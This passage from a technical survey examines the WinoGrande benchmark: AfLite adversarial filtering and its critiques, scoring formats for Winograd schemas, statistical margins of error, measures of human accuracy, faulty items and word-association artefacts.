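Drawing one twin at random does not stop this rule from working, because the cue changes along with the special word. The pattern is likely to recur because the workers had to write about people or objects with contrasting qualities, and a model trained on thousands of such pairs could learn it.

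Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote an algorithm called AfLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", to find predictable items without anyone first having to name the pattern that makes them predictable. Adversarial filtering means removing the items whose answers a chosen model, called the adversary, can predict. In this case the adversary was RoBERTa.

### How the algorithm works

About 53,000 sentences had passed the workers' checks. AfLite filters them in six steps:

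1. Train RoBERTa on 6,000 of the items, using 5,000 to learn from and 1,000 to check its progress, and then discard all 6,000.
2. Use the trained model to turn each of the other 47,000 items into an embedding. This is a list of numbers that the model computes from a text, and texts that the model treats alike get similar lists.
3. Pick 10,000 items at random and train a linear classifier on their embeddings and answers. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and chooses option 1 or option 2 depending on the total. Have it predict the answers to all the items it did not train on. Do this 64 times, with a new random 10,000 each time.
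4. Give each item a score, which is the share of the predictions for it that were right.
5. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, but only if they score at least 0.75.
6. Repeat from step 3 with the remaining items. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500 items or when no more than 10,000 are left.

In the first round, each of the 64 classifiers trains on 10,000 of the 47,000 items and predicts the other 37,000, so an item gets about 64 × 37,000/47,000 ≈ 50 predictions. If 45 are right, its score is 0.9 and it is a candidate for removal. It might still stay if 500 other items score higher. In the next round the classifiers train without those 500, and if they had learned the item's pattern mainly from them, its score could drop below the 0.75 cutoff for removal.

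Scores are less reliable in the late rounds because each item gets fewer predictions. With 12,282 items left, the number that survived the filtering, each classifier predicts only 2,282 items, and an item gets about 12 predictions. If the predictions were independent and each had a 60% chance of being right, an item would reach a score of 0.75 by luck about 1% of the time with 50 predictions and about 23% of the time with 12. These figures are rough because the classifiers share much of their training data, but luck clearly played a larger part in the late rounds.

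AfLite trains about 4,500 classifiers over about 70 rounds to reduce 47,000 items to 12,282. This is feasible because RoBERTa computes the embeddings only once, whereas an earlier method of adversarial filtering retrained the whole model in every round.

Three of WinoGrande's four authors later explained the algorithm more fully. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, define the bias of a set *S* as the accuracy that classifiers can be expected to reach on items they did not train on:

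bias(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ *p*(*i*),

where |*S*| is the number of items and *p*(*i*) is the probability that a classifier trained on a random part of *S*, without item *i*, predicts *i* correctly. AfLite's scores are estimates of *p*(*i*). The ideal filter would find the subset with the lowest bias among all those above a chosen size, but there are far too many subsets to check. AfLite instead keeps removing the items with the highest scores. It may miss the best subset, because each removal changes the scores of the items that remain.

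Le Bras and colleagues also tested whether the repeated rounds matter. They used SNLI, a set of 550,000 sentence pairs in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When they removed the most predictable items all at once, using a single model to identify them, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on what remained. It scored 62.6% on a set of the same size left by the full procedure.

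The classifiers are simple, but their embeddings come from RoBERTa, one of the strongest language models of 2019, fine-tuned on 5,000 WinoGrande items. AfLite therefore removes items that a briefly fine-tuned RoBERTa reliably gets right for whatever reason.

### The filtered set

Sakaguchi and colleagues split the 12,282 items left after AfLite into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development (checking a model while building it) and 1,767 for testing. They also released the removed items as extra training material, and reported a total of 43,972 items.

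Hugging Face and TensorFlow, a software library that distributes datasets, both list 40,398 training items in the released files, while the WinoGrande paper gives 40,938. The paper's figure probably has two digits swapped. According to the paper, AfLite removed 31,000 of the released items, which is closer to the 31,150 implied by the smaller count than to the 31,690 implied by the larger one. The total across the training, development and test sets would then be 43,432. AfLite kept all the development and test items but removed about three-quarters of the training items.

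To see what the filter had changed, Sakaguchi and colleagues reduced each embedding to a single number, its position along the direction in which the embeddings varied most. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the distribution of these numbers for items whose answer is option 1 with the distribution for items whose answer is option 2. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

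| Items | Divergence between the two answers |
|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2.53 |
| After removing items at random | 2.51 |
| After filtering by word statistics | 2.42 |
| After AfLite | 0.12 |

The word-statistics filter calculated how strongly each word was associated with option 1, added up the values for each sentence and kept only twin pairs whose two sentences had similar totals. It barely helped, which supports the claim that the patterns were not tied to single words. The drop to 0.12 was measured with the same RoBERTa embeddings that AfLite used for filtering, so it confirms that AfLite removed the pattern it was built to remove, but does not rule out patterns that a different model could detect.

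The researchers also tested models on only the text around the blank, such as "because the _ is too large". BERT scored 51.9% and RoBERTa 50.0%, about the same as guessing, so this text alone rarely reveals the answer. It is unclear how much AfLite contributed to this, because there is no matching score for the unfiltered items and the workers had already rejected sentences where this text revealed the answer. The test cannot detect clues elsewhere in the sentence, like the word "anxiety" next to "Robert".

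### The 2019 scores

| System | Trained on | Correct on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | – | 94.0% |
| RoBERTa | the full training set | 79.1% |
| RoBERTa | 10,234 items | 74.7% |
| RoBERTa | 2,558 items | 67.6% |
| RoBERTa | 640 items | 58.6% |
| RoBERTa | 160 items | 50.4% |
| RoBERTa | the 9,248 filtered items only | about 50% |
| BERT | the full training set | 64.9% |
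| BERT | the 9,248 filtered items only | about 50% |
| RoBERTa | Rahman and Ng's student-written pairs | 58.9% |
| BERT | Rahman and Ng's student-written pairs | 51.0% |
| Several older language models combined | general text | 50.9% |
| Program that searches the web for evidence | – | 49.6% |

RoBERTa scored 15 points below humans, and Sakaguchi and colleagues concluded that earlier tests had overestimated the common sense of language models. After the same training on the students' pairs, RoBERTa scored 83.1% on the original Winograd collection but 58.9% on WinoGrande. Part of that gap arose because the researchers had chosen WinoGrande's test questions by removing the ones that were easy for RoBERTa.

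RoBERTa scored about 50% when trained only on the items that AfLite kept, a result that appears only in a footnote but matters for interpreting the 79.1%. With about the same number of items picked at random from the full training set, it scored 74.7%. The amount of training data therefore cannot explain the difference, and nearly everything RoBERTa learned from the training set must have come from items that AfLite had marked as predictable.

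RoBERTa may have learned something useful about the task from the removed items that it could not learn from the remaining ones, because AfLite keeps items from which a model like RoBERTa can learn little about the others. Or the test set may still contain weak versions of the removed patterns, and RoBERTa may have learned to use them. The scores fit either explanation, so a high score on the filtered test set does not show that a model has avoided the patterns the filter was meant to catch.

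Sakaguchi and colleagues extended the trend in RoBERTa's scores and estimated that the models of the time would need more than 118,000 training items to match people. Researchers soon came close to human accuracy without collecting more WinoGrande items. Kocijan and colleagues report that T5, a larger language model from Google, reached 84.6% in 2020 after training on WinoGrande, and 89.4% when researchers added other question-answering sets. UNICORN, a version of T5 trained on several common-sense tests, scored 91.2% in 2021. Kocijan and colleagues thought the filter had failed in its purpose, because in their view common-sense reasoning had made little progress in the meantime.

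### Filtering with a single model

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting items on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. They worry mainly that such a test can reward a model for being different rather than better.

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right and have no errors in common. If a researcher keeps only the 20 questions the first model got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second 100%, although they were equally accurate on the full set. AfLite is less extreme because it removes only items that most of the classifiers predict correctly, but it favours other models over RoBERTa in the same way.

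The filtered items may be harder for every model. Le Bras and colleagues ran AfLite on SNLI three times, each time with embeddings from a different model, and then trained and tested models on the remaining items.

| Source of the embeddings | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 91.3% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| ESIM, an older and weaker network | 74.7% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 61.8% | 71.4% | 80.3% |
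| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 62.6% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa lost nearly 14 points on items filtered with a much weaker model. BERT did worse on items filtered with RoBERTa than on items filtered with BERT, so the strength of the filtering model mattered more here than whether it was also the model being tested.

It is difficult to separate the two effects with only three adversaries. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used 18. It adapted AfLite to filter only test items and applied it to four sets, two similar to SNLI and two made up of common-sense questions. Stronger adversaries generally left items that were harder for all the models. On MNLI, one of the sets similar to SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary.

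The ranking of the 18 models changed with the choice of adversary. When a model was ranked on items filtered with that same model, it nearly always fell several places and never rose. Some reshuffling is natural when scores are close, but chance alone would have moved some models up.

RoBERTa's 79.1% on WinoGrande therefore probably understates how well it compared with other types of model, so the rise to T5's 84.6% may overstate how much better the newer model was. Phang and colleagues advise against using the adversary to measure how difficult a filtered set is. They also suggest filtering with several different models at once, which would take much more computation.

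*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese-language test of medical safety for language models, checks for this problem. It was built using models from five families, which might have helped other models from those families, so the paper compares 15 such models with three from outside. With the Claude and GPT models excluded, the remaining eight averaged 5.96 for safety and the three outside models averaged 6.17. Any advantage therefore did not extend to every family, although three outside models are too few for a firm conclusion.

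### Artefacts, knowledge and faulty items

AfLite measures only how predictable an item is, so it cannot distinguish predictions based on an artefact from predictions based on the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. In the climbing pair, a model might match favourable words with each other, or it might have learned that stronger climbers attempt harder walls, which is common sense. Sakaguchi and colleagues treated the pair as biased because the same word-matching rule also solves unrelated pairs, such as the one about the monkey. That argument is reasonable for two examples, but it may not apply to all of the more than 30,000 items that AfLite removed.

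Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that a filter that removed every predictive pattern would leave nothing to learn. In their example, two inputs are each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if they differ. The answer can always be predicted from both inputs together, but not from either one alone. Removing that pattern as well would mean adding every combination again with the opposite answer, and no model could then learn the task. WinoGrande's filtered training items come close to being unlearnable for RoBERTa.

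They also point out that much common sense consists of defaults that are usually right. For example, if a statue won't fit into a suitcase, a reader who knows nothing else should assume that the statue is too large, even though the suitcase might have small compartments. A filter that treats such defaults as bias removes some of what the Winograd schemas were meant to test. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that filtering removes some misleading patterns and can help models do better on new data, but they doubt that it can remove all such patterns, because larger models find subtler ones.

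The best evidence that AfLite removes real shortcuts comes from SNLI. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the full set, on 182,000 filtered items and on 182,000 random ones, then tested it on HANS, a set designed to catch models that label one sentence as following from another because the two share words. On one type of HANS question, the model scored 94.1% after filtered training, 88.4% after full training and 56.6% after random training. Filtered training also beat full training on the other two types, by 17 to 18 points. On seven measures from two other test sets, the two differed by less than three points. The filter therefore weakened one known shortcut without much loss elsewhere. On WinoGrande, however, a model trained on the filtered items did not beat guessing on the filtered test.

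Human scores on SNLI also fell after filtering, from 88.1% to 77.8%, though much less than the models' scores did. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledged that AfLite may remove items that are just easy. Bowman and Dahl add that it can remove every item testing a skill that the filtering model already has, even though the task still requires that skill.

Faulty items may also be more common among those that survive. Phang and colleagues measured how often the five people who had labelled each SNLI and MNLI item agreed. Agreement was high for items that AfLite removed in its first round, lower for the surviving items, and lower still with stronger adversaries. They could not tell whether the items with low agreement were difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. They suggest that if people genuinely disagree about an item, a test should ask models to predict the spread of human answers instead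 of a single correct one.

WinoGrande accepted an item if two of its three checkers chose the intended answer, so AfLite may have kept a disproportionate number of the items on which checkers disagreed. The Estonian translators found 89 flawed test questions, all of which had survived the filter. Without a similar count for the removed items, this doesn't show whether filtering raised the share of flawed questions.

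Recent models make this problem more pressing, because they fail on fewer sound questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, in which errors in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases examined. The audit did not involve adversarial filtering, but a filter that kept only the questions such models get wrong would keep many faulty ones.

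*ExAct* (2025), which tests whether models can match videos of physical skills with experts' comments, uses a narrower filter that avoids some of these difficulties. The researchers gave several language models the five possible comments without the video, and removed a question if more than 20% of the models chose the right one. A model should not be able to identify the right comment without seeing the video, so this filter targets a clearly illegitimate way of answering. But models that merely guess are right 20% of the time on average, so the filter must also remove some sound questions by chance. The same idea is hard to apply to WinoGrande, where the sentence contains everything a model needs apart from common sense.

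### Broken twins

AfLite scores the two sentences of a pair separately, so it can remove one and keep the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the 12,282 filtered questions, or about 4,100, have no twin. Kocijan and colleagues did their own count and found 56%, or about 6,900.

Levesque and colleagues had also planned to use only one twin from each pair, but they would have picked it at random. AfLite keeps the twin that its classifiers get right less often. For instance, if the classifiers always chose the first-named candidate, AfLite would remove the twin for which that was right and keep the other.

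AfLite's repeated rounds limit the bias that filtering can introduce. If the second-named candidate were the right answer in most of the surviving sentences, the next set of classifiers would learn to choose it, and AfLite would start removing those sentences too. But this protection is weaker than a random draw, which works against every rule that ignores the special word. AfLite balances only the patterns that a linear classifier can find in RoBERTa's embeddings.

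The word-statistics filter that Sakaguchi and colleagues used for comparison kept or removed both twins together. AfLite could have done the same by scoring each pair as a unit, which would have left more questions for scoring methods that give credit only when a model answers both twins correctly.

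## Scoring rules, set size and human accuracy

Two papers can test the same model on the same sentences and report different scores, because there are several ways to turn a sentence into a question. Levesque planned a multiple-choice test, and later researchers added three other formats. The sentence in which the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because "it" is too big looks like this in each of them:

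| Format | What the model gets | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The sentence, the question "What is too big?" and two options, the trophy and the suitcase | The trophy |
| Filled blank | Two copies of the sentence, one ending "because the trophy is too big" and the other "because the suitcase is too big" | The model gives the trophy copy a higher probability |
| True or false (SuperGLUE) | The sentence with "it" and "the suitcase" marked, and the question whether "it" refers to the suitcase | False |
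| Entailment (WNLI) | The sentence, then the statement "The suitcase is too big", and the question whether the statement follows | False |

### Two ways to score a filled blank

A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, used this to answer Winograd schemas with models that had never trained on solved examples. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and compared the results, using two scoring rules. If the sentence consists of the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the pronoun is word number *k*, and *c* is the candidate that replaces it, the rules are

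full(*c*) = *P*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₖ₋₁, *c*, *w*ₖ₊₁, …, *w*ₙ)

partial(*c*) = *P*(*w*ₖ₊₁, …, *w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ₋₁, *c*).

Full scoring asks how probable the whole sentence is. Partial scoring asks how probable the words after the candidate are, given everything up to and including the candidate. The two are related by

full(*c*) = *P*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₖ₋₁) × *P*(*c* | *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ₋₁) × partial(*c*).

The first factor is the same for both candidates, so the rules differ only in the middle one, the probability that the candidate comes next. Suppose a model gives "the suitcase" a probability of 0.02 after "because" and "the trophy" only 0.01. It gives "is too big" a probability of 0.002 after "the suitcase" and 0.003 after "the trophy". Partial scoring compares 0.002 with 0.003 and correctly chooses the trophy. Full scoring compares 0.02 × 0.002 with 0.01 × 0.003 and chooses the suitcase.

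In this schema the special word comes last, so the model's preference for "the suitcase" at that point is the same in both twins and can't distinguish them. Trinh and Le found that such preferences caused most of full scoring's mistakes. But partial scoring can also lose information. If the special word comes before the pronoun, as when Jim "yelled at" or "comforted" Kevin because he was upset, the probability of each name may depend on the special word, and partial scoring leaves that probability out.

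Trinh and Le's best single model for general text got 56.4% on the 273 Winograd sentences with partial scoring and 53.8% with full scoring. On the 60 PDP contest problems, full scoring did better, with 60.0% against 53.3% for partial scoring. Trinh and Le attributed this difference of four questions to the small size of the set. For their combined models, they reported results with the rule that had worked better on each set, which was full scoring for PDP (70.0%) and partial scoring for the Winograd sentences (61.5%). Choosing a rule this way tends to raise the reported score a little.

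The choice of scoring rule can affect comparisons between models. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2019) tested two sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, on the 273 sentences. The larger one scored 64.5% with full scoring and 69.2% with partial, a gap of 13 questions. The smaller one, with less than a sixth as many parameters, scored 55.7% and 61.5%. Comparing the smaller model's partial score with the larger model's full score would put them only three points apart.

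### Why scores in different formats are not comparable

Guessing on two-option multiple-choice questions scores 50% on average. On SuperGLUE's version, a program that always gives the answer that is most often correct scores 65.1%, according to *WinoGrande*. An ensemble of RoBERTa models scored 89.0% on SuperGLUE's version, and a single RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande scored 90.1% on the 273 sentences. The scores differ by 1.1 points, but the first covers 68% of the distance from its baseline to a perfect score and the second covers 80%.

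The formats also set different tasks. In multiple choice, a model only has to find the better candidate. In a true-or-false question, it sees one candidate and has to decide whether that candidate is good enough. Suppose "it" refers to the trophy, and a model gives the trophy a 45% chance of being the answer and the suitcase 30%. The model would get the multiple-choice question right, but it would answer "false" for both candidates and get one of the two true-or-false questions wrong.

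WNLI, short for Winograd Natural Language Inference, presents pronoun problems as entailment questions. It is part of GLUE, the collection of language tests that preceded SuperGLUE, and has 634 questions for training, 70 for validation and 145 for testing. The statement the model has to judge never mentions a pronoun, so the model has to work out that the task is about one. In 2018, BERT-based systems did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer. Kocijan and colleagues report that the questions became much easier once researchers converted them back into pronoun problems, and a system that did so reached 74.7% in 2019. They treat WNLI and SuperGLUE's task as one dataset, although WNLI's parts add up to 849 questions and *WinoGrande* counts 804 in SuperGLUE's version.

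Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, suspected that changes of this sort explained much of the rise on SuperGLUE from chance to 89%, since there was little other evidence that models had become so much better at reasoning. On two Winograd-style sets, they changed the task step by step from the older format to the newer one. Switching to multiple choice alone added between 2 and 6 points. Other changes, such as reusing the part of the model that predicts words, made the results less sensitive to the training settings. None of these changes affects what the models knew beforehand, so part of the rise came from better use of that knowledge.

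### How researchers score WinoGrande now

The answers to WinoGrande's 1,767 test questions are unpublished, so most papers on language models report scores on the 1,267 development questions, as *WinoWhat* (2025) explains, though the Estonian team reports scores on the test questions. For models whose probabilities are available, the usual method is partial scoring, which fills the blank with each option and compares the probabilities of the words that follow. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that many laboratories use for such tests, works this way. Companies that sell access to their models often do not provide these probabilities, so researchers put the sentence and both options in a prompt and ask the model to choose.

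*WinoWhat* lists 66.6% for Pythia 12B, 69.2% to 80.2% for different sizes of Llama 2, 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 87.5% for GPT-4. GPT-4's score comes from a few-shot test, in which the prompt includes some solved questions. These show the model what kind of answer to give, so they can raise its score without improving its common sense. The order of the models is probably right, but a gap of three or four points between two of them could come from how they were tested.

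### Twin scoring

Most scores count each sentence separately. Twin scoring gives credit only when a model answers both sentences of a pair correctly. *Back to Square One* (2021) proposes a more general form, group scoring, which gives a model the score of its worst answer in a group of related sentences.

A model that guesses each answer independently has a ½ × ½ = 25% chance of getting both twins in a pair right. A rule that ignores the special word gets exactly one twin of every pair right, so its twin score is 0. A model that guessed on one twin and gave the opposite answer on the other would score 50%, knowing only that the sentences were twins. To prevent this, an examiner has to present the twins separately.

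Models with the same ordinary accuracy can have different twin scores. A model that is right on 80% of sentences must be right on both twins in at least 60% of pairs, and could be in as many as 80%. If its errors fell at random, the figure would be 64%. A score of 60% means that its mistakes are spread over many pairs and that it often fails to change its answer when the special word changes. A score of 80% means that it gets both twins right in most pairs and both wrong in the rest. Consistency on KnowRef also compares two versions of a sentence, but it counts a pair as a success even when the model is wrong on both.

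Twin scoring needs complete pairs, and adversarial filtering left many WinoGrande sentences without a twin. The development set would contain about 420 complete pairs if a third of its sentences are single, as Sakaguchi and colleagues estimate, or about 280 if 56% are, as a later count found. Both figures assume that the single sentences are spread evenly across the dataset and that no pair is split between its parts.

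### How precise a score can be

A score on a finite set is an estimate of how a model would do on all questions of the same kind. If the questions are independent, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of questions.

| Set | Questions | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP contest problems | 60 | ±13 points | ±8 points |
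| WNLI test questions | 145 | ±8 points | ±5 points |
| Winograd collection | 273 | ±6 points | ±4 points |
| WinoGrande, development | 1,267 | ±3 points | ±2 points |
| WinoGrande, test | 1,767 | ±2 points | ±1 point |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. The winning score in the 2016 contest, 58%, is compatible with a true accuracy of about 46% to 71%. The margin accounts only for chance in which questions were included, not for a flaw shared by all of them.

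Small sets also make it hard to rank models. On the 273 sentences, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 and the RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande scored 90.1%, a difference of five questions. Both models answered the same questions, so only those that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. Suppose there were 25 such questions, and RoBERTa was right on 15 of them and GPT-3 on 10. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 42% of the time.

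The formula assumes that answers to different questions are independent, but answers to twin sentences are not. A model that has learned how containers work will probably get both trophy sentences right. In the extreme case, where a model is always right or wrong on both twins, the 273 sentences count as only about 137 independent questions, and the margin at 50% grows from 6 to more than 8 points. In contrast, a rule that ignores the special word gets exactly one sentence in every complete pair right, so its score does not vary at all. Drawing one twin at random from each pair, as Levesque intended, avoids both problems but halves the number of questions.

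Questions about the same passage are also related. The PDP contest allowed up to three per text, so its 60 problems came from at least 20 texts. If a program got either all or none of each text's questions right, the margin of error could be as large as 22 points. In the 2016 trial with human readers, Davis and colleagues gave nobody both halves of a schema, because reading one half might have influenced how a person understood the other.

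### The dispute over 273 sentences

Trichelair and colleagues said the Winograd collection's main drawback was its limited size. They calculated that a program guessing at random would get more than 150 of the 273 sentences (55%) right about 4% of the time, and that the best of ten such programs would do so 37% of the time. They also objected that the collection had no separate questions for tuning a system, so researchers could end up tuning on the test itself.

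Their calculation fits how research is published, since people try many versions of a system and report the best. On 60 two-choice questions, the best of ten random guessers would score above 55% about 87% of the time. On WinoGrande's 1,267 development questions, that would happen about once in 500 attempts.

Kocijan and colleagues replied that the collection was never meant for training, because there is no point in training a program specifically to solve Winograd schemas, and that it was large enough for a test. A poll needs a big sample to tell 48% from 52%, but the schemas only had to distinguish people, who score about 95%, from the programs of 2011, which scored little better than 50%. If a program gets 50 out of 100 right, they calculated, one can be about 1 − 10⁻³⁶ confident that its true accuracy is not 95%.

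Trichelair and colleagues asked whether a score slightly above 50% is evidence of any ability. When researchers have tried several systems, 273 sentences are too few to show that it is. Kocijan and colleagues instead asked whether the test can distinguish a person from a guesser, and even 100 sentences are plenty for that.

The first question mattered most in 2018, when the best published scores were below 65%. Models reached 90% soon afterwards, and researchers then wanted to know whether a model at 90% had caught up with people at 92% or 96%. Neither argument is enough to answer that, and the collection is too small to tell, since its margin of error is 4 points.

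### Three meanings of human accuracy

Papers usually compare a model with a single figure for people, but the figures for different sets measure different things.

| Set | Human accuracy | Who answered | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | 90.9% | 19 people, 108 problems | The average of their individual scores |
| WinoGrande | 94.0% | Three crowd workers per question | Questions on which the majority chose the official answer |
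| KnowRef | 92% | Six native speakers, 100 sampled questions | Answers that matched both the majority and the official answer |

A majority vote hides individual mistakes. On every PDP problem, most readers chose the intended answer, so the same answers that average 90.9% correct would score 100% by majority vote. WinoGrande's 94% can't be converted exactly to an average accuracy per worker without the individual votes. If each worker is right with probability *q* and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³, which reaches 94% when *q* is about 85%. Mistakes are probably not independent, since a confusing sentence misleads several people at once, so the typical worker was probably more accurate than that. A model that scores 90% on WinoGrande, 4 points below the published human figure, might still do better than the average worker.

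Emami and colleagues used a stricter rule for KnowRef. An answer counted as correct only if it matched both the majority answer and the official one, so when most of the six speakers rejected the official answer, nobody got credit for that question. With only 100 questions, the human accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 5 points.

Even for one set, reported human accuracy varies between studies. In 2015, David Bender had 403 crowd workers answer 40 questions each from the Winograd collection, and they were right 92.1% of the time. *WinoGrande* reports 96.5% for its own workers on the collection, and Rudinger and colleagues mention 86.5% in a footnote. RoBERTa's 90.1% is above the last of these figures and below the other two. Human scores also differ for reformatted versions of the collection. *WinoGrande* gives 100% on SuperGLUE's version, whereas Kocijan and colleagues list 96.1%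 for WNLI, which they consider the same questions.

Human accuracy also depends on which answers people are allowed to give. In the PDP trial, people could mark a question as ambiguous, which counted against the average. Davis and colleagues wanted to find faulty questions, and guesses would have been less useful for that. A program doesn't have this option, and will get about half of the two-choice questions right by guessing.

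### Wrong and ambiguous answers

The trial also tested the organisers' own 89 unpublished schemas, with nine readers seeing each sentence. On three of the 178 sentences, fewer than half of the readers chose the intended answer. At least eight readers agreed on both sentences in only 62 of the 89 schemas. Even the people who drew up the rules wrote some faulty questions, so a set without such a trial probably contains some too.

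Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 15 older benchmarks, including 200 questions from the Winograd collection. They gave each question to several leading language models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. In the Winograd set, they found five badly written questions and no wrong answers in the key. Removing the five questions lowered the average number of errors per model from 16.6 to 15.0, so faulty questions caused about 10% of the errors. In most of the other benchmarks, they caused more than half, including 77% on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems.

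The 24 models, current in January 2025, still made between 3 and 39 real mistakes on the 195 cleaned questions, even though most had been told to reason step by step. In one question, someone without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models said "it" was the pen instead of the coffee. So the errors that remain near the top of a scale are not necessarily noise. But 195 questions are too few to distinguish the best models from each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made three mistakes and OpenAI's o1 made five.

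This method finds only faults that make some model disagree with the key, so nobody checks an ambiguous sentence if every model reads it as its writer intended. Five is therefore a minimum count of faulty questions, as Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge. The Estonian translators, who read every WinoGrande test question closely, found 5% faulty, twice the share in the Winograd sample.

Questions in other commonsense tests can be much worse. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning (2024)* reports 5,000 plausibility ratings of answers to 250 questions from two such tests. For more than 20% of the questions, the answer people rated most plausible was not the official one. Language models scored low on those questions, and their scores varied widely. Pronoun questions usually offer only two candidates, which leaves less room for an equally good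 rival answer.

Faulty questions limit how high a model can legitimately score. Guessing on WinoGrande's faulty questions lowers a model's score by about 2.5 points, so a model that scored 99% would have to match the answer key more often than chance on questions where the sentence does not support the key's answer. It might have memorised those answers or learned the habits of the people who wrote the questions.

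The human figure has the same limit. If the majority answer of three workers was right 94% of the time, it disagreed with the answer key on about 106 of the 1,767 test questions, and the translators found 89 faulty questions. Nobody has published a comparison of the two lists, but if they overlap heavily, most of the human errors are errors in the questions. A model that scores 96% could then owe its lead over people to questions that have no right answer, rather than to better understanding of the sentences.

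## Word associations, dataset artefacts and leaked answers

A model can answer a sound question correctly without the reasoning the question is meant to require. To find out how often this happens, researchers have compared a model's scores across groups of questions, or before and after deleting parts of the questions or rewording them.

### Word association in the original collection

Levesque and his colleagues banned sentences that word association could solve, but they did not enforce the ban rigorously. Trichelair and colleagues checked the 273 sentences by showing three annotators only the clause with the pronoun and the two candidates. In one schema, a tree falls in a storm and crashes through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired (or removed). The annotators saw only "get it repaired", the tree and the roof. People talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing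 trees, so the roof is the likelier answer even without the rest of the sentence.

A sentence counted as associative only if all three annotators saw a strong link to one candidate and none to the other. Thirty-seven sentences, 13.5% of the collection, met this standard. Language models did much better on these than on the rest.

| System | 37 associative sentences | Other 236 sentences |
|---|---|---|
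| 14 language models combined | 83.8% | 60.6% |
| Smaller GPT-2, full scoring | 73.0% | 53.0% |
| Larger GPT-2, partial scoring | 91.9% | 65.7% |
| Program that searches the web for evidence | 50.0% | 58.3% |

The web-search program ignores the candidates' own words, so it had no associations to use and gained nothing on the associative sentences. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) report in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* that people did slightly better on the non-associative sentences. The researchers also tried a rule that picks the candidate that occurs more often with the special word in BERT's training text. It did almost as well as the language models on the associative sentences and no better than guessing on the others.

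Associations can also involve whole phrases. In an example from Kocijan and colleagues, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and he "will be moving out of it on Thursday". In May 2021, Google reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house".

The associative sentences inflated the early scores by a few points. The larger GPT-2 scored 69.2% on the whole collection and 65.7% without them. The effect was greater for weaker models. The smaller GPT-2 got about 15 more answers right than it would have by guessing, and more than half of those came from the 37 associative sentences.

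The associative sentences have a negligible effect on the scores of later models. A RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande scored 89.7% on all 273 sentences in the collection and 89.5% on the 236 that are not associative. A model that scores 95% on the full collection must score at least 94% on those 236, even if it gets every associative sentence right.

Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two candidates in the 131 sentences where this made sense. The accuracy of the 14 combined models fell from 63.4% to 53.4%, and that of the larger GPT-2 with partial scoring fell from 67.9% to 61.8%. GPT-2's consistency was 63%, meaning it chose the same name in more than a third of the sentences even though the correct answer had changed. Part of its success on the original sentences therefore depended on the positions of the candidates.

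### Deleting the text that a reader needs

*Back to Square One* looks for artefacts, unintended patterns in a dataset that give away the right answer, by removing text that a person would need to answer. One version of each sentence omits both candidates, so the trophy sentence becomes "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Another keeps only the clause with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. A person could not do this reliably, so a model that does better than guessing must be using some other clue.

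The researchers trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tested it only on sentences that have a twin. This left 136 pairs from the Winograd collection and 284 from WinoGrande's development set, where more than half of the sentences have no twin. They counted both the single sentences the model got right and the pairs in which it got both sentences right.

| Test | Sentences right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
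| Guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Winograd collection, full sentences | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Winograd collection, candidates deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Winograd collection, pronoun clause only | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| WinoGrande, full sentences | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande, candidates deleted | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| WinoGrande, pronoun clause only | 53.1% | 22.3% |

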